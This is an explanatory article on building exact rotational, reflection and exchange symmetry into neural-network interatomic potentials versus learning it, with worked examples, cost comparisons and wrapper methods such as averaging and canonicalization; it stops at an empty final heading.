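# Built-in versus learned symmetry in neural networks: when exact invariance still has to be designed in

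## What is an exact symmetry, and what is an approximate one?

A prediction task has a symmetry when changing the input in a certain way leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it by a fixed rule. Turning a photograph of a galaxy upside down doesn't change the galaxy's type, and a molecule in empty space has the same energy whichever way it points. Scientists who train neural networks on such tasks have to decide whether to build the symmetry into the network or have the network learn it.

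Designers can build a network that obeys the symmetry whatever weights it learns. This is called a constrained model, and its symmetry is exact. An unconstrained model is free to break the symmetry and has to learn it from examples, so its symmetry is approximate. The usual way to teach it is data augmentation, in which each training step applies a random transformation, such as a rotation, to both the example and the correct answer, and trains the network on the result. Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *How simple can you go?*, trained their molecular model MD-ET on two randomly rotated and mirrored copies of every structure.

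Researchers have argued longest over this choice in the simulation of molecules and materials, and one small molecule is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### A water molecule, turned

A single water molecule in empty space has a potential energy, which is one number, and a force on each of its three atoms, which can be drawn as an arrow. If the molecule is turned by 40 degrees, the energy stays the same, while the arrows keep their lengths and turn by 40 degrees too.

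Two rotations in a row are equivalent to a single rotation, and every rotation can be undone by a rotation. A set of transformations with these properties is a symmetry group. The orbit of an input is everything the group can turn it into. Under the group of rotations, the orbit of a water molecule is that molecule in every possible orientation.

Write x for the molecule, g for a transformation in the group, gx for the transformed molecule and f for the function that gives the answer. The energy obeys

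f(gx) = f(x),

which is invariance: f has one value along the whole orbit. The forces obey

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x),

which is equivariance. Here ρ(g) stands for whatever the transformation does to the answer. For a force under rotation, it is the same 3×3 matrix that turned the atoms. For an energy it does nothing, so invariance is a special case of equivariance.

Some quantities turn in more complicated ways than arrows do. Physicists classify them by angular order, a number that determines how a quantity changes under rotation. An order-0 quantity is a plain number, an order-1 quantity is an arrow with three components, an order-2 quantity has five components, and each higher order adds two more. The polarizability of a molecule, which measures how easily an electric field displaces its electrons, has one part of order 0 and one of order 2. Descriptions of the electron density can need order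 6 or higher, according to *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026).

### The symmetries of a set of atoms

Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) list the standard symmetries of a molecule in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. The molecule's energy stays the same under translation (shifting the whole molecule), rotation, reflection (replacing it with its mirror image) and exchange (swapping two atoms of the same element).

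A computer has to store the two hydrogens of water in some order, and a badly designed model could break exchange symmetry by returning a different energy for each order. Some respectable models also break this symmetry, including the older force fields CHARMM and AMBER. They assign every atom a fixed type according to its bonds, so two carbon atoms of different types are not interchangeable.

A reflection turns a right hand into a left hand, which no rotation can do. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, which have the same energy. A quantity's parity is how it behaves under reflection or inversion. Inversion sends every point through the centre to the opposite side, which is equivalent to a reflection plus a half-turn.

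A model can get rotations right and reflections wrong. The thumb, forefinger and middle finger of the right hand, held at right angles, can stand for three arrows v₁, v₂ and v₃. The product v₁·(v₂×v₃) is the volume of the box that the arrows span, with a plus or minus sign. It stays the same however the hand turns, but has the opposite sign for the left hand. A number that behaves this way is called a pseudoscalar. If a model's design covers only rotations, its energy can include a pseudoscalar, and the model will then give a molecule and its mirror image different energies. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* that several current models have this design.

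Almost all modern models build in translation and exchange symmetry. They differ in whether they also build in rotation symmetry, and a model called "unconstrained" is usually one that can break it.

### Energies, forces and where they come from

An interatomic potential is a function that takes the positions and elements of a set of atoms and gives their energy and the forces on them. Molecular dynamics, the step-by-step simulation of moving atoms, needs these forces at every step, and a run can have millions of steps. Quantum mechanical calculations give accurate forces, but even the faster approximations, chiefly density functional theory (DFT), are too slow for large systems or long runs. So researchers run DFT on a collection of structures and train a network to reproduce the results. These results are the reference calculations, and a potential's reported error is nearly always measured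 against them, not against experiment.

The force on atom i is −∂E/∂rᵢ, the negative gradient of the energy E with respect to the atom's position rᵢ. A model that predicts the energy and differentiates it produces conservative forces. A model can instead predict the force vectors with a separate output, and these are called direct forces. As Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) explain in *The dark side of the forces*, conservative forces do zero total work when the atoms move around any closed loop, because the energy at the end equals the energy at the start. The work done by direct forces need not be zero. Direct forces are faster to predict, since differentiation typically makes a prediction take two to three times as much computation.

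*MatCalc* (2026), a software package for testing potentials, reports the size of this mismatch for two versions of a model called Orb. The conservative version's forces agreed with the slope of its energy to 0.001 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), where an ångström is about the length of a chemical bond. The direct version's forces were off by 0.06 eV/Å. In a simulation of silicon with the direct version, the total energy, which should have stayed constant, rose by 4.5 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom every picosecond (a trillionth of a second). For comparison, the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature is about 25 meV.

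A model can conserve energy without being rotationally symmetric, and it can be rotationally symmetric without conserving energy. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, scored 64 published potentials between 0 and 1 on properties that the true energy has exactly. One direct-force model from the eSEN family scored 0.93 for rotation and 0.01 for how well its forces matched the slope of its energy along a stretched bond. PET-OAM-XL, an unconstrained model that gets its forces by differentiating its energy, scored 0.00 for rotation and 1.00 for the match between forces and energy. A deviation of only 1 meV in energy, or 1 meV/Å in force, lowers the rotation score to 0.37, so a model that scores 0 can still be useful.

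### Measuring the approximation

How far is an unconstrained model from the symmetry it is supposed to have? Turn the input, run the model, turn the output back to the original frame, and repeat for many rotations. If the model is exactly equivariant, the turned-back outputs all coincide. If it is not, they scatter, and the equivariance error is the size of the scatter over the orbit:

A(x) = √⟨ ‖ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx) − μ(x)‖² ⟩.

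The angled brackets denote an average over all transformations g, and μ(x) is the average of the turned-back outputs, so A(x) is the standard deviation of those outputs. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) prove in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* that A(x) is zero only when the model is exactly equivariant. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* that five to ten random rotations are enough for a stable estimate of A(x) on molecular tasks.

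An example with two atoms shows what the number means. Suppose two identical atoms sit at a fixed distance from each other, and their true energy is E₀ whichever way the bond points. A flawed model returns

E(θ) = E₀ + ε cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between the bond and some fixed axis, say the vertical of the laboratory, and ε is 10 meV. The model gives the right energy when the bond lies across the axis and an energy 10 meV too high when it lies along it.

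The orbit here is the set of all directions of the bond. When directions are spread evenly over a sphere, u = cos θ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The mean of u² is then 1/3 and the mean of u⁴ is 1/5, so u² has variance 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 and standard deviation 0.298. The equivariance error is 0.298 × 10 meV, or about 3 meV.

Because the energy depends on angle, the same flaw also produces a torque, −dE/dθ = ε sin 2θ. This is zero when the bond lies along the axis or across it, and it peaks at 10 meV per radian at 45 degrees. The true torque on two atoms alone in space is zero, but in a simulation the model would keep pushing the bond towards the horizontal. For a bond of 2 Å, the peak torque amounts to a sideways force of only 5 meV/Å on each atom. The average force error of MD-ET on its own evaluation data was about 30 meV/Å, so a defect of this size can easily go unnoticed within an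 ordinary test error.

Shifting the pair, swapping its atoms or inverting it through its centre leaves this model's energy unchanged. The forces are the exact slope of the energy, so they are conservative. The model's only error is that it has a preferred direction in space.

Averaging over all directions removes the preference but not the whole error. The average energy is E₀ + ε/3, still 3.3 meV too high. The model's mean squared error is the square of this offset plus the square of the equivariance error, about 11 + 9 = 20 meV². Shen and colleagues show that the same split holds for any model under a squared-error loss, and they use it to calculate what share of a network's loss comes from imperfect symmetry. In the two-atom case, the share is 4/9.

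In real models, the size of the equivariance error depends on the quantity being predicted. Domina and colleagues measured it in the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), an unconstrained network that learns rotational symmetry through data augmentation. It was typically 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for direct forces.

Hänseroth and Dreßler checked their own tests on a larger version of the two-atom model. They added a term, c Σ(Rᵢ·n)², to an exact textbook potential. The term depends on each atom's position Rᵢ along a fixed direction n, and for two atoms on either side of the origin it reduces to ε cos²θ. They then rotated a cluster of 13 atoms. The cluster is so regular that the added energy was the same in every orientation, so the energy test found no defect. But the forces, which should have rotated with the cluster, were off by 0.21 eV/Å. A test of invariance on one convenient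 structure can therefore miss a broken symmetry completely.

### A guarantee and a small error

For a constrained model, f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) holds for every setting of the weights and every input, so it holds before and after training, and for molecules unlike anything in the training data. The design guarantees this, so tests only need to check for programming mistakes. For an unconstrained model, researchers instead measure the error in meV for particular weights, averaged over a sample of test structures and rotations. Even if that average is small, the error could be large on a structure outside the sample.

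In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) are generally comfortable with approximate symmetry. They simulated water with PET and found that the broken symmetry had negligible effects in the liquid. Even so, they warn that "no amount of testing can guarantee that there are no corner cases". They found one themselves when a model trained only on liquid water predicted a false torque on a lone water molecule.

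The guarantee has limits too. It is exact only up to the computer's rounding error, which is very small. For the textbook potential without the added term, Hänseroth and Dreßler's test gave a deviation of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, on a scale where 1 stands for 1 meV or 1 meV/Å. The guarantee covers only the group that the designer chose. DPA-4-Pro, which builds in rotations but not reflections, scored 0.99 on their rotation test and 0.04 on their mirror test. The guarantee also doesn't ensure accuracy. A network that returned zero for every molecule would be perfectly invariant, and Hänseroth and Dreßler made a version of their potential that had perfect symmetry but nearly four times the energy error of the direction-dependent one.

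Whether to guarantee exact symmetry depends on its benefits and on the extra computation it requires, and researchers disagree about the computation. Shen and colleagues say that networks with built-in rotation symmetry are 10 to 100 times slower than networks without it, and attribute part of the gap to less optimized code. Lysogorskiy and colleagues answer that newer algorithms carry out the exact angular calculations about as efficiently as the rest of the network, and they see no evidence that computational demands force anyone to give up exact symmetry.

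The benefit is harder to quantify. An error of 3 meV is about a ninth of the thermal energy at room temperature, which is too small to matter in most single predictions. But a simulation repeats the error in the same direction at each of its millions of steps.

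## How is a symmetry built into a network?

A neural network is a chain of layers, and a chain of equivariant layers is itself equivariant. When the molecule rotates, each layer's output changes by a fixed rule that the next layer is built to handle, so the final output also changes by a fixed rule. A designer who wants exact symmetry therefore restricts every layer to equivariant operations. It is hard to find such operations that can still represent real chemistry and don't take too long to compute.

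### Shifts and swaps

Translation is the easiest symmetry to build in. The network receives relative positions rᵢⱼ = rⱼ − rᵢ instead of the atoms' positions rᵢ. Shifting the whole molecule adds the same vector to every position, and that vector cancels in every difference.

Exchange symmetry comes from adding things up. The network stores a list of numbers hᵢ, called features, for each atom i, and the list starts out encoding only the element. In each round the network computes a message from every neighbour j within a cutoff distance (often 6 Å), adds the messages, and updates the list:

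mᵢ = Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, rᵢⱼ)

hᵢ′ = U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

M and U are small networks, the same for all atoms. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping the two hydrogens of water changes nothing. After the last round, the network turns each list into an atomic energy and adds up these energies too. In *IANN*, Ai, Qin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt many well-known potentials in one software framework, and all of them follow this scheme. They differ mainly in how M handles the direction of rᵢⱼ.

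The unconstrained choice is to feed the three components of rᵢⱼ into M as ordinary numbers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) use such a network as their baseline in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. The network has exact translation and exchange symmetry but has to learn rotational symmetry. To make rotational symmetry exact too, a designer must restrict the form of M and U.

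### Distances and angles

The simplest restriction is to give M only the length of rᵢⱼ. Rotations and reflections don't change lengths, so every feature is invariant, and so is the energy E. The forces are the negative gradient of E. If E(Rx) = E(x) for every rotation R, then rotating the molecule rotates the forces with it. As Wu, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics*, a network with purely invariant features can therefore produce equivariant and conservative forces.

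Distances alone lose information, though. In a water molecule, both hydrogens lie 0.96 Å from the oxygen, and the angle between the bonds is 104.5 degrees. Straightening the molecule without stretching its bonds raises its true energy by more than 1 eV, but the oxygen receives the same two messages. The distance between the hydrogens grows from 1.52 to 1.92 Å, but the network can detect this only if the hydrogens also exchange messages.

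Adding the angles between pairs of neighbours fixes this case but not every case. Place four identical atoms on a circle around a central atom, at these positions:

- arrangement A: 0, 45, 135 and 180 degrees
- arrangement B: 0, 45, 90 and 225 degrees

In both A and B, the four neighbours are equally far from the central atom, and the six angles between pairs of them are 45, 45, 90, 135, 135 and 180 degrees. But no rotation or reflection turns A into B, because the gaps around the circle are 45, 90, 45 and 180 degrees in one and 45, 45, 135 and 135 degrees in the other. A network that sums any function of distance and angle over all pairs of neighbours gives the central atom the same features in both arrangements. To separate them in one round, it has to use functions of three neighbours at a time.

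Researchers call the number of atoms in one such term the body order, which is two for a distance, three for an angle and four for the twist angle along a chain of atoms. GemNet-OC, the invariant model in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison, uses terms up to body order four. Listing the terms takes much more computation as the body order rises, because an atom with 50 neighbours has 1,225 pairs of neighbours and 19,600 triples.

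### Vector channels

A network can obtain angles with less computation if it stores arrows as well as plain numbers for each atom. Three operations on arrows preserve rotational symmetry: multiplying an arrow by an invariant number, adding two arrows, and taking the dot product of two arrows, which gives an invariant number. Applying an ordinary nonlinear function to each component does not. ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero, so it would erase the arrow (−1, 0, 0) but keep the same arrow after a half-turn, (1, 0, 0). Such functions may therefore act only on invariant numbers.

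The best-known minimal design is EGNN, which Satorras, Hoogeboom and Welling introduced in 2021. Its one arrow per atom is a copy xᵢ of the atom's position, which each layer moves:

mᵢⱼ = φₑ(hᵢ, hⱼ, |xᵢ − xⱼ|²)

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + C Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) φₓ(mᵢⱼ)

hᵢ′ = φₕ(hᵢ, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ)

C is a constant, and the three functions φ are ordinary, unrestricted networks because their inputs are all invariant. If the molecule rotates, every difference xᵢ − xⱼ rotates with it, and so does xᵢ′. Other models, including PaiNN and the version of EGNN that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained, store several vectors per atom.

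The vectors from water's oxygen atom to its two hydrogens add up to a vector 1.18 Å long. If the molecule were straightened, they would add up to zero. A network can therefore capture the bond angle with this one sum, without listing pairs of neighboring atoms.

But arrows can cancel. The four hydrogens of methane sit at the corners of a tetrahedron around the carbon, and their arrows add to zero. The arrows would also add to zero if the hydrogens sat at the corners of a square centered on the carbon, at the same distance from it.

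### Features of higher angular order

Spherical harmonics extend the arrow idea by turning a direction into 2ℓ+1 numbers for each angular order ℓ. Order 0 gives a constant, order 1 gives the direction itself, and order 2 gives five numbers built from products such as xy and 3z² − 1. When the direction rotates, the numbers of one order mix only with each other, according to a matrix set by the rotation. So a network can add, scale and take dot products of these features as it does with arrows.

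Suppose the carbon adds up the order-ℓ harmonics of its four hydrogens and takes the dot product of the sum with itself. Up to a constant, the result equals

Σⱼ Σₖ P_ℓ(cos θⱼₖ),

where θⱼₖ is the angle between neighbours j and k, and P_ℓ is a standard polynomial: P₁(c) = c and P₂(c) = (3c² − 1)/2. For order 1 the result is zero for both the tetrahedron and the square. For order 2 it is zero for the tetrahedron and 4 for the square. The network has summed over all pairs of neighbours at the cost of a single pass through them, and each higher order gives a finer description of the angles.

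Dot products only give plain numbers. The general way to combine two features into new ones, directions included, is the tensor product. Take the arrows a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (1, 1, 0). Multiplying every component of a by every component of b gives nine numbers, which split into three groups:

- One number of order 0, the dot product a·b = 1, which no rotation changes.
- Three numbers of order 1, the cross product a×b = (0, 0, 1), which turns like an arrow.
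- Five numbers of order 2, the symmetric remainder. Written as a 3×3 matrix, it has rows (2/3, 1/2, 0), (1/2, −1/3, 0) and (0, 0, −1/3). Its diagonal sums to zero, so it holds five independent numbers.

If both arrows turn by 90 degrees about the x-axis, b becomes (1, 0, 1) and the dot product is still 1. The cross product becomes (0, −1, 0), so it has turned by the same 90 degrees. The five remaining numbers mix only with one another. Under inversion, a and b both change sign, but the cross product doesn't because the two signs cancel, which makes it a pseudovector. Its dot product with a third arrow is a pseudoscalar, whose sign distinguishes right-handed from left-handed arrangements.

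For features f and g of orders ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the component m₃ of the order-ℓ₃ part is

Σ C f_m₁ g_m₂,

summed over m₁ and m₂. The fixed numbers C are the Clebsch–Gordan coefficients, and they are zero unless ℓ₃ lies between |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| and ℓ₁ + ℓ₂. Training cannot touch them. It only sets how strongly each combination of orders contributes, and this is what makes the symmetry hold for any weights.

Tensor field networks (2018) introduced this construction, which multiplies a neighbour's features by the spherical harmonics of the direction to that neighbour. NequIP used it to build an interatomic potential. After summing the messages, MACE also multiplies the sum by itself, which raises the body order without listing triples of atoms. Wu and colleagues report that this let MACE reach competitive accuracy with only two rounds of messages.

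### What a tensor product costs

A feature that holds every order from 0 to L has (L+1)² numbers. A full tensor product combines two such features into a third, so there are (L+1)⁶ possible terms, and the computation can grow as the sixth power of L. The network repeats the product for every pair of neighbours, called an edge. *TrimSO(2)* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a training batch of EquiformerV3 with 399 atoms and 17,940 edges.

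In 2023 Passaro and Zitnick introduced eSCN, a method that needs less computation, which the eSEN, UMA and EquiformerV3 models now use. Before computing a message, the network rotates the features so that the edge lies along the z-axis. For each order ℓ, the spherical harmonics of the edge direction have components m = −ℓ to ℓ. After the rotation only the m = 0 component is non-zero, so most of the terms in the product vanish.

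The only symmetry left to respect is rotation about the edge itself. Turning by an angle α about the edge turns each pair of components (x₊, x₋), labelled +m and −m, by the angle mα. A layer that respects this can mix components of different orders, but only those with the same m, and only in this form:

u₊ = a x₊ − b x₋

u₋ = b x₊ + a x₋

Here a and b are learned weights, two for each pair of orders. There are infinitely many ways to rotate an edge onto the z-axis, differing by a spin about it, and this form gives the same final message for all of them. The network then rotates the message back and adds it to the others. The cost grows as L³:

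| Highest order L | Numbers per feature | Terms in the full product | Multiplications with the edge aligned, both rotations included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 | 28 |
| 2 | 9 | 729 | 99 |
| 4 | 25 | 15,625 | 475 |
| 6 | 49 | 117,649 | 1,323 |

The third column overstates the cost of a good implementation, which skips the coefficients that are zero. The difference in growth remains.

Edge alignment also helps to explain why many fast designs keep rotation symmetry and drop reflection symmetry. For ordinary features, reflecting the molecule in a plane that contains the edge reverses the sign of x₋ and leaves x₊ alone, so the two equations above still hold only if b = 0. The b term is a cross product: the cross product of an arrow (x, y, z) with the edge direction (0, 0, 1) is (y, −x, 0), which swaps two components and reverses one sign. A designer who wants reflection symmetry has to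 give up b, or store every feature in two versions, one for each parity, and keep track of which is which. Ignoring reflections keeps all the weights in one dense matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast. Liao, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) state in *EquiformerV3* that all their operations respect rotations and translations, and leave inversion aside. Without reflection symmetry, the energy can differ between mirror images, which matters in some simulations.

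### EquiformerV3 and the speed of constrained models

EquiformerV3 is a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, built from equivariant parts. For each edge, it joins the features of the two atoms, rotates them to align the edge, applies two layers of the restricted form with a nonlinear step between them, and rotates the result back. It drops all components with |m| above 2 while the edge is aligned, which further reduces computation. An invariant attention weight sets how much each neighbour contributes, and this weight falls smoothly to zero at the cutoff distance so that the energy has no jumps.

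Between rounds of messages, EquiformerV3 multiplies features with less computation than the Clebsch–Gordan sum needs. It treats each feature as a function on a sphere, evaluates two such functions on a grid of points, multiplies them point by point, and converts the result back. The computation then scales as L⁴ instead of L⁶. A pointwise product is the same in either order, so it loses the cross-product part, which changes sign when a and b are swapped.

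The grid can break exact symmetry. EquiformerV2 applied a nonlinear activation function to the values on the grid, which creates ripples too fine for the grid to resolve. At L = 6, with a grid of 18 × 18 points, Liao and colleagues measured an equivariance error of 3 × 10⁻³. In EquiformerV3 the activation function acts only on an invariant number, and the grid values are only multiplied together. With 20 × 20 points the error falls to 10⁻⁶, the level of rounding error, but with 18 × 18 points it is 2 × 10⁻², worse than the old method. This is because converting a product back from the grid involves patterns that repeat up to 3L = 18 times around the sphere, and a grid needs more than 18 points around to integrate them exactly. A constrained model's exact symmetry can thus depend on grid resolution, which may look like a setting that affects only efficiency.

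Multiplying the features together also adds expressive power, and without it high angular order is of little use. Liao and colleagues tested whether their network could tell apart pairs of atomic environments after one round of messages, including pairs with equal distances but different angles. With two older activation functions, it did no better than guessing, however many layers followed. With the new one, a single layer separated the pair that differed only in angles, and two layers separated every pair tested.

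Inefficient software accounted for a good part of the training time of equivariant networks such as EquiformerV2. On two million structures from a catalysis dataset, rewriting EquiformerV2's code cut training from 270 to 154 GPU-hours with no change in accuracy. The full EquiformerV3 took 171 GPU-hours and lowered the force error from 19.7 to 18.2 meV/Å. Wang and colleagues later changed how the same calculations move through memory, and trained eSEN, UMA and EquiformerV3 2.1 to 2.9 times faster than the official code.

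*FACTO* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the simulation speed of several potentials on a crystal of 1,000 silicon atoms. The score in the table combines accuracy in predicting crystal stability, crystal structure and thermal conductivity, where 1 is the best possible.

| Model | Rotation built in? | Force evaluations per second | Time for a million steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTO-S | yes | 149.6 | 1.9 hours | 0.855 |
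| FACTO-XL | yes | 29.8 | 9.3 hours | 0.890 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | yes | 19.4 | 14 hours | 0.795 |
| ORB v3 | no | 14.3 | 19 hours | 0.860 |
| EquiformerV3 | yes | 1.8 | 6.3 days | 0.902 |
| eSEN | yes | 1.8 | 6.5 days | 0.888 |

Liu and colleagues designed FACTO for speed, but they timed every other model in its fastest available implementation. The MACE model trained on less data than the others, which lowers its score.

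The constrained models in this table differ in speed by a factor of about 80, and the unconstrained ORB v3 falls in the middle of that range, though its direct-force versions are faster. Shen and colleagues estimate that built-in rotational symmetry makes a network 10 to 100 times slower. Their estimate therefore fits designs that do heavy computation on every edge at high order, but not constrained models in general.

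FACTO is fast because it never computes a full tensor product. Like EGNN, it only scales features, adds them and takes their dot products, but it uses features up to order 6 instead of vectors. It also does all its large matrix multiplications once per atom rather than once per edge, which saves a lot of computation in silicon, where each atom has dozens of edges.

*E2Former-V3* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) saves time differently, by doing less computation for easy atoms. In one test system, a piece of RNA in water, only 608 of 15,961 atoms are heavy atoms outside the water. The model stops at order 2 and updates hydrogen atoms half as often as the others, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor with similar force error. A more aggressive version, which also shrinks the features of water, is four to six times as fast, but its force error rises from 8.1 to 11.3 meV/Å.

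### Are plain numbers enough?

In principle, a network needs none of these higher-order features. Villar and colleagues proved in 2021 that any function of a set of arrows that is invariant under rotations and reflections can be written using only their dot products. Any equivariant function whose output is an arrow can be written as

f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ,

where v₁ to vₙ are the input arrows and each f is an invariant function of their dot products.

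In water, for example, the arrows from the oxygen to the two hydrogens lie in a plane. Reflecting the molecule in that plane changes nothing, so the force on the oxygen can't change either and must lie in the plane. Every arrow in the plane is a combination of the two bond arrows, so the force is too. If the function has to respect rotations but not reflections, this argument fails, and the formula needs cross products as well.

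The theorem guarantees that suitable functions f exist, but it doesn't specify how large a network must be to learn them. These functions depend on the whole table of dot products, which has 1,275 separate entries for an atom with 50 neighbours, and they must not depend on the order of the neighbours. Summing a function over the entries makes the result independent of the order but discards information. For example, arrangements A and B give the same sum because their tables contain the same numbers in different places. Distinguishing them requires working with triples of neighbours or exchanging further rounds of messages.

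Higher-order features avoid the lists because the network sums over the neighbours first and multiplies afterwards. Invariant designs remain competitive at moderate resolution. HIP-HOP, a model built on rotation-invariant features, took 12.7 microseconds per atom, compared with 30.2 for an EquiformerV3 with about as many parameters, according to *Rotation-Invariant Machine Learning for Highly Symmetric Molecular Configurations* (2026). But raising n_max, which controls the size of HIP-HOP's basis, from 4 to 7 increased the time to 203 microseconds. Higher orders also seem to make the task easier to learn. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised the maximum order of eSEN from 2 to 4, its error fell faster with each increase in computing, which bears on whether the extra computation in higher-order layers is worthwhile in large models.

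## Can an ordinary network be made exactly symmetric from outside?

A designer can also leave the layers unrestricted, as in an ordinary Transformer, and put the symmetry in a wrapper around the network. The wrapper rotates the molecule into one or more new orientations, runs the network on each, rotates the outputs back and combines them.

### Averaging over a group

Let G be a symmetry group with |G| elements and f any network. The group average of f is

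F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ ρ(g) f(g⁻¹x),

summed over every g in G. To check that F is equivariant, transform the input by some h in the group. The terms become ρ(g) f(g⁻¹hx). Writing each g as hk turns a term into ρ(h)ρ(k) f(k⁻¹x), and k runs over the whole group just as g did. So F(hx) = ρ(h)F(x) whatever the weights of f, and for a finite group a computer can evaluate the sum in full.

If f already has the symmetry, all the terms in the average are equal and F equals f, so averaging doesn't rule out any symmetric function. The 2023 review *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* adds that F is the symmetric function closest to f in the mean-square sense.

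The smallest useful group to average over is inversion, which has two elements. If a potential respects rotations but gives mirror images different energies, running it on a molecule and its inverted copy and averaging the two energies gives exactly the same result for both.

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, compared averaging with built-in symmetry while measuring how much data a known symmetry saves. The task was to classify points in a ring by a petal pattern that repeats n times around it. A network trained on all n rotated copies of each point but given only one copy at test time missed the target accuracy in cases where the symmetric model reached it. When the network also averaged over the copies at test time, it matched the symmetric model exactly, including on validation at every epoch. But Adly's symmetric model was an ordinary network with its output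 averaged over the n rotations, so the two computed the same function. The result doesn't carry over to tensor-product layers.

### All rotations need a grid

There are infinitely many rotations, so the sum becomes an integral and a computer has to approximate it on a grid. Sometimes a very small grid is enough. Take the flawed two-atom model again, with energy E₀ + ε cos²θ and ε = 10 meV. Turning the molecule one way has the same effect as turning the model's fixed axis the other way, so choose three orientations that put the axis along x, y and z. If the bond points along the unit vector (u_x, u_y, u_z), the three runs give

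E₀ + εu_x², E₀ + εu_y² and E₀ + εu_z².

The squares of a unit vector's components sum to 1, so the average is E₀ + ε/3 for every bond direction. Averaging the three runs completely removes the equivariance error and the false torque, leaving only the constant offset ε/3.

If the flaw is instead ε cos⁴θ, the same three orientations give ε/3 when the bond lies along x, y or z, and ε/9 when it lies along a diagonal of the cube. The result therefore still depends on direction. Adding the cube's four diagonals, with a weight of 2/15 for each of the three axes and 3/20 for each diagonal, gives ε/5 in every direction, which is the average over all directions. This takes seven runs.

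Three axes average out the cos²θ flaw but not the cos⁴θ one, because cos²θ contains only patterns of order 0 and 2, while cos⁴θ also contains one of order 4, which varies too quickly over the sphere. Lebedev grids, developed by the mathematician Vyacheslav Lebedev, are small sets of weighted points that average every pattern up to a chosen order exactly. The three axes and the seven lines above are the two smallest. A molecule that isn't a straight line also needs several rotations about each direction.

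A trained network's error contains patterns of many orders, so averaging over a finite grid of rotations reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Langer and colleagues averaged PET over grids of 18 and 75 rotations, or 36 and 150 orientations with inverted copies included. The false torque on a single water molecule fell as the grid grew.

Thirty-six runs per step would make most simulations too slow, but Langer and colleagues found two faster schemes. The symmetry-breaking part of PET's energy changes slowly as the atoms move, so they ran the plain model at every step and corrected it with the average only at every tenth, for about 4.6 runs per step. Alternatively, a simulation can apply one random rotation before each run. This adds almost no computation and leaves no lasting preferred direction, but it introduces noise that disturbs energy conservation, so the simulation needs a gentle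 thermostat (an algorithm that holds the temperature steady) to counteract it.

Averaging improves accuracy only by removing the scatter in predictions over the orbit. Domina and colleagues found that this scatter made up 10% of PET's total error for energies and 31% for direct forces. Because errors combine as squares, perfect averaging would lower the total error by only about 0.5% for energies and 5% for direct forces. Bigi and colleagues averaged a large PET model over a small Lebedev grid for a benchmark on crystals. Most scores barely changed, but the error in relaxed crystal shapes fell from 0.070 to 0.060, matching the best competing model with built-in rotation symmetry.

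### Frames computed from the input

*Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (Puny, Atzmon and colleagues, 2021) shows that an exact average can run over a frame, a small set of transformations computed from the input, instead of the whole group. The frame has to transform with the input, so that 𝓕(gx) = g𝓕(x). The proof for group averaging then works unchanged, so the symmetry is exact.

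For a set of atoms, the method uses the centre of the atoms and their three principal axes, the directions of greatest, intermediate and least spread. These axes turn with the molecule. Either direction along each axis can be positive, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose the signs, and four of them involve no reflection. Exact rotation symmetry therefore takes four runs of the network, and exact symmetry under both rotations and reflections takes eight.

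Puny and colleagues compared frame averaging with constrained layers. In predicting the positions of five charged particles after a fixed time, a plain message-passing network with frame averaging had an error of 0.0057. EGNN, with about as many parameters, had an error of 0.0071 and took about 50% longer per prediction. They also estimated the direction perpendicular to the surface at each point of randomly rotated 3D shapes. On the smallest dataset, the error was 0.121 for an ordinary network with data augmentation, 0.144 for a version whose hidden features were all vectors, and 0.071 for the ordinary network with frame averaging. Neither constrained network used the higher angular orders that now dominate interatomic potentials, so these results show only that frame averaging can beat simple constrained designs.

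### A single standard pose

Canonicalization reduces the frame to one element. A function h picks a pose for the input, the network f works in that pose, and the wrapper turns the answer back:

φ(x) = h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹x).

The whole model is equivariant if h is equivariant, meaning h(gx) = g h(x). A rule for water might put the oxygen at the origin, the first hydrogen on the x-axis and the second in the xy-plane.

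Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, train a small constrained network to choose the pose instead. For 3D points, it outputs vectors, which the Gram–Schmidt procedure turns into three perpendicular axes. Another version scores candidate poses and picks the lowest-scoring one. The pose network can be shallow because f does the difficult part of the task. On images, particle dynamics and 3D shapes, they found that the method was competitive with existing equivariant methods in accuracy and made predictions faster.

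The function h cannot be exactly equivariant on inputs that have symmetries of their own. Carbon dioxide, for example, is a straight molecule, so a rotation g about its axis leaves it unchanged, and gx = x. Equivariance would then require h(x) = g h(x), which is impossible. Kaba and colleagues therefore relax the condition, as *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) also does, so that the pose only has to be right up to a transformation that leaves the input unchanged. This is enough for an energy, because all the permitted poses give f the same input, but not for forces. The true force on each atom of carbon dioxide points along the axis, and f could still predict a sideways component.

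### How a chosen pose can jump

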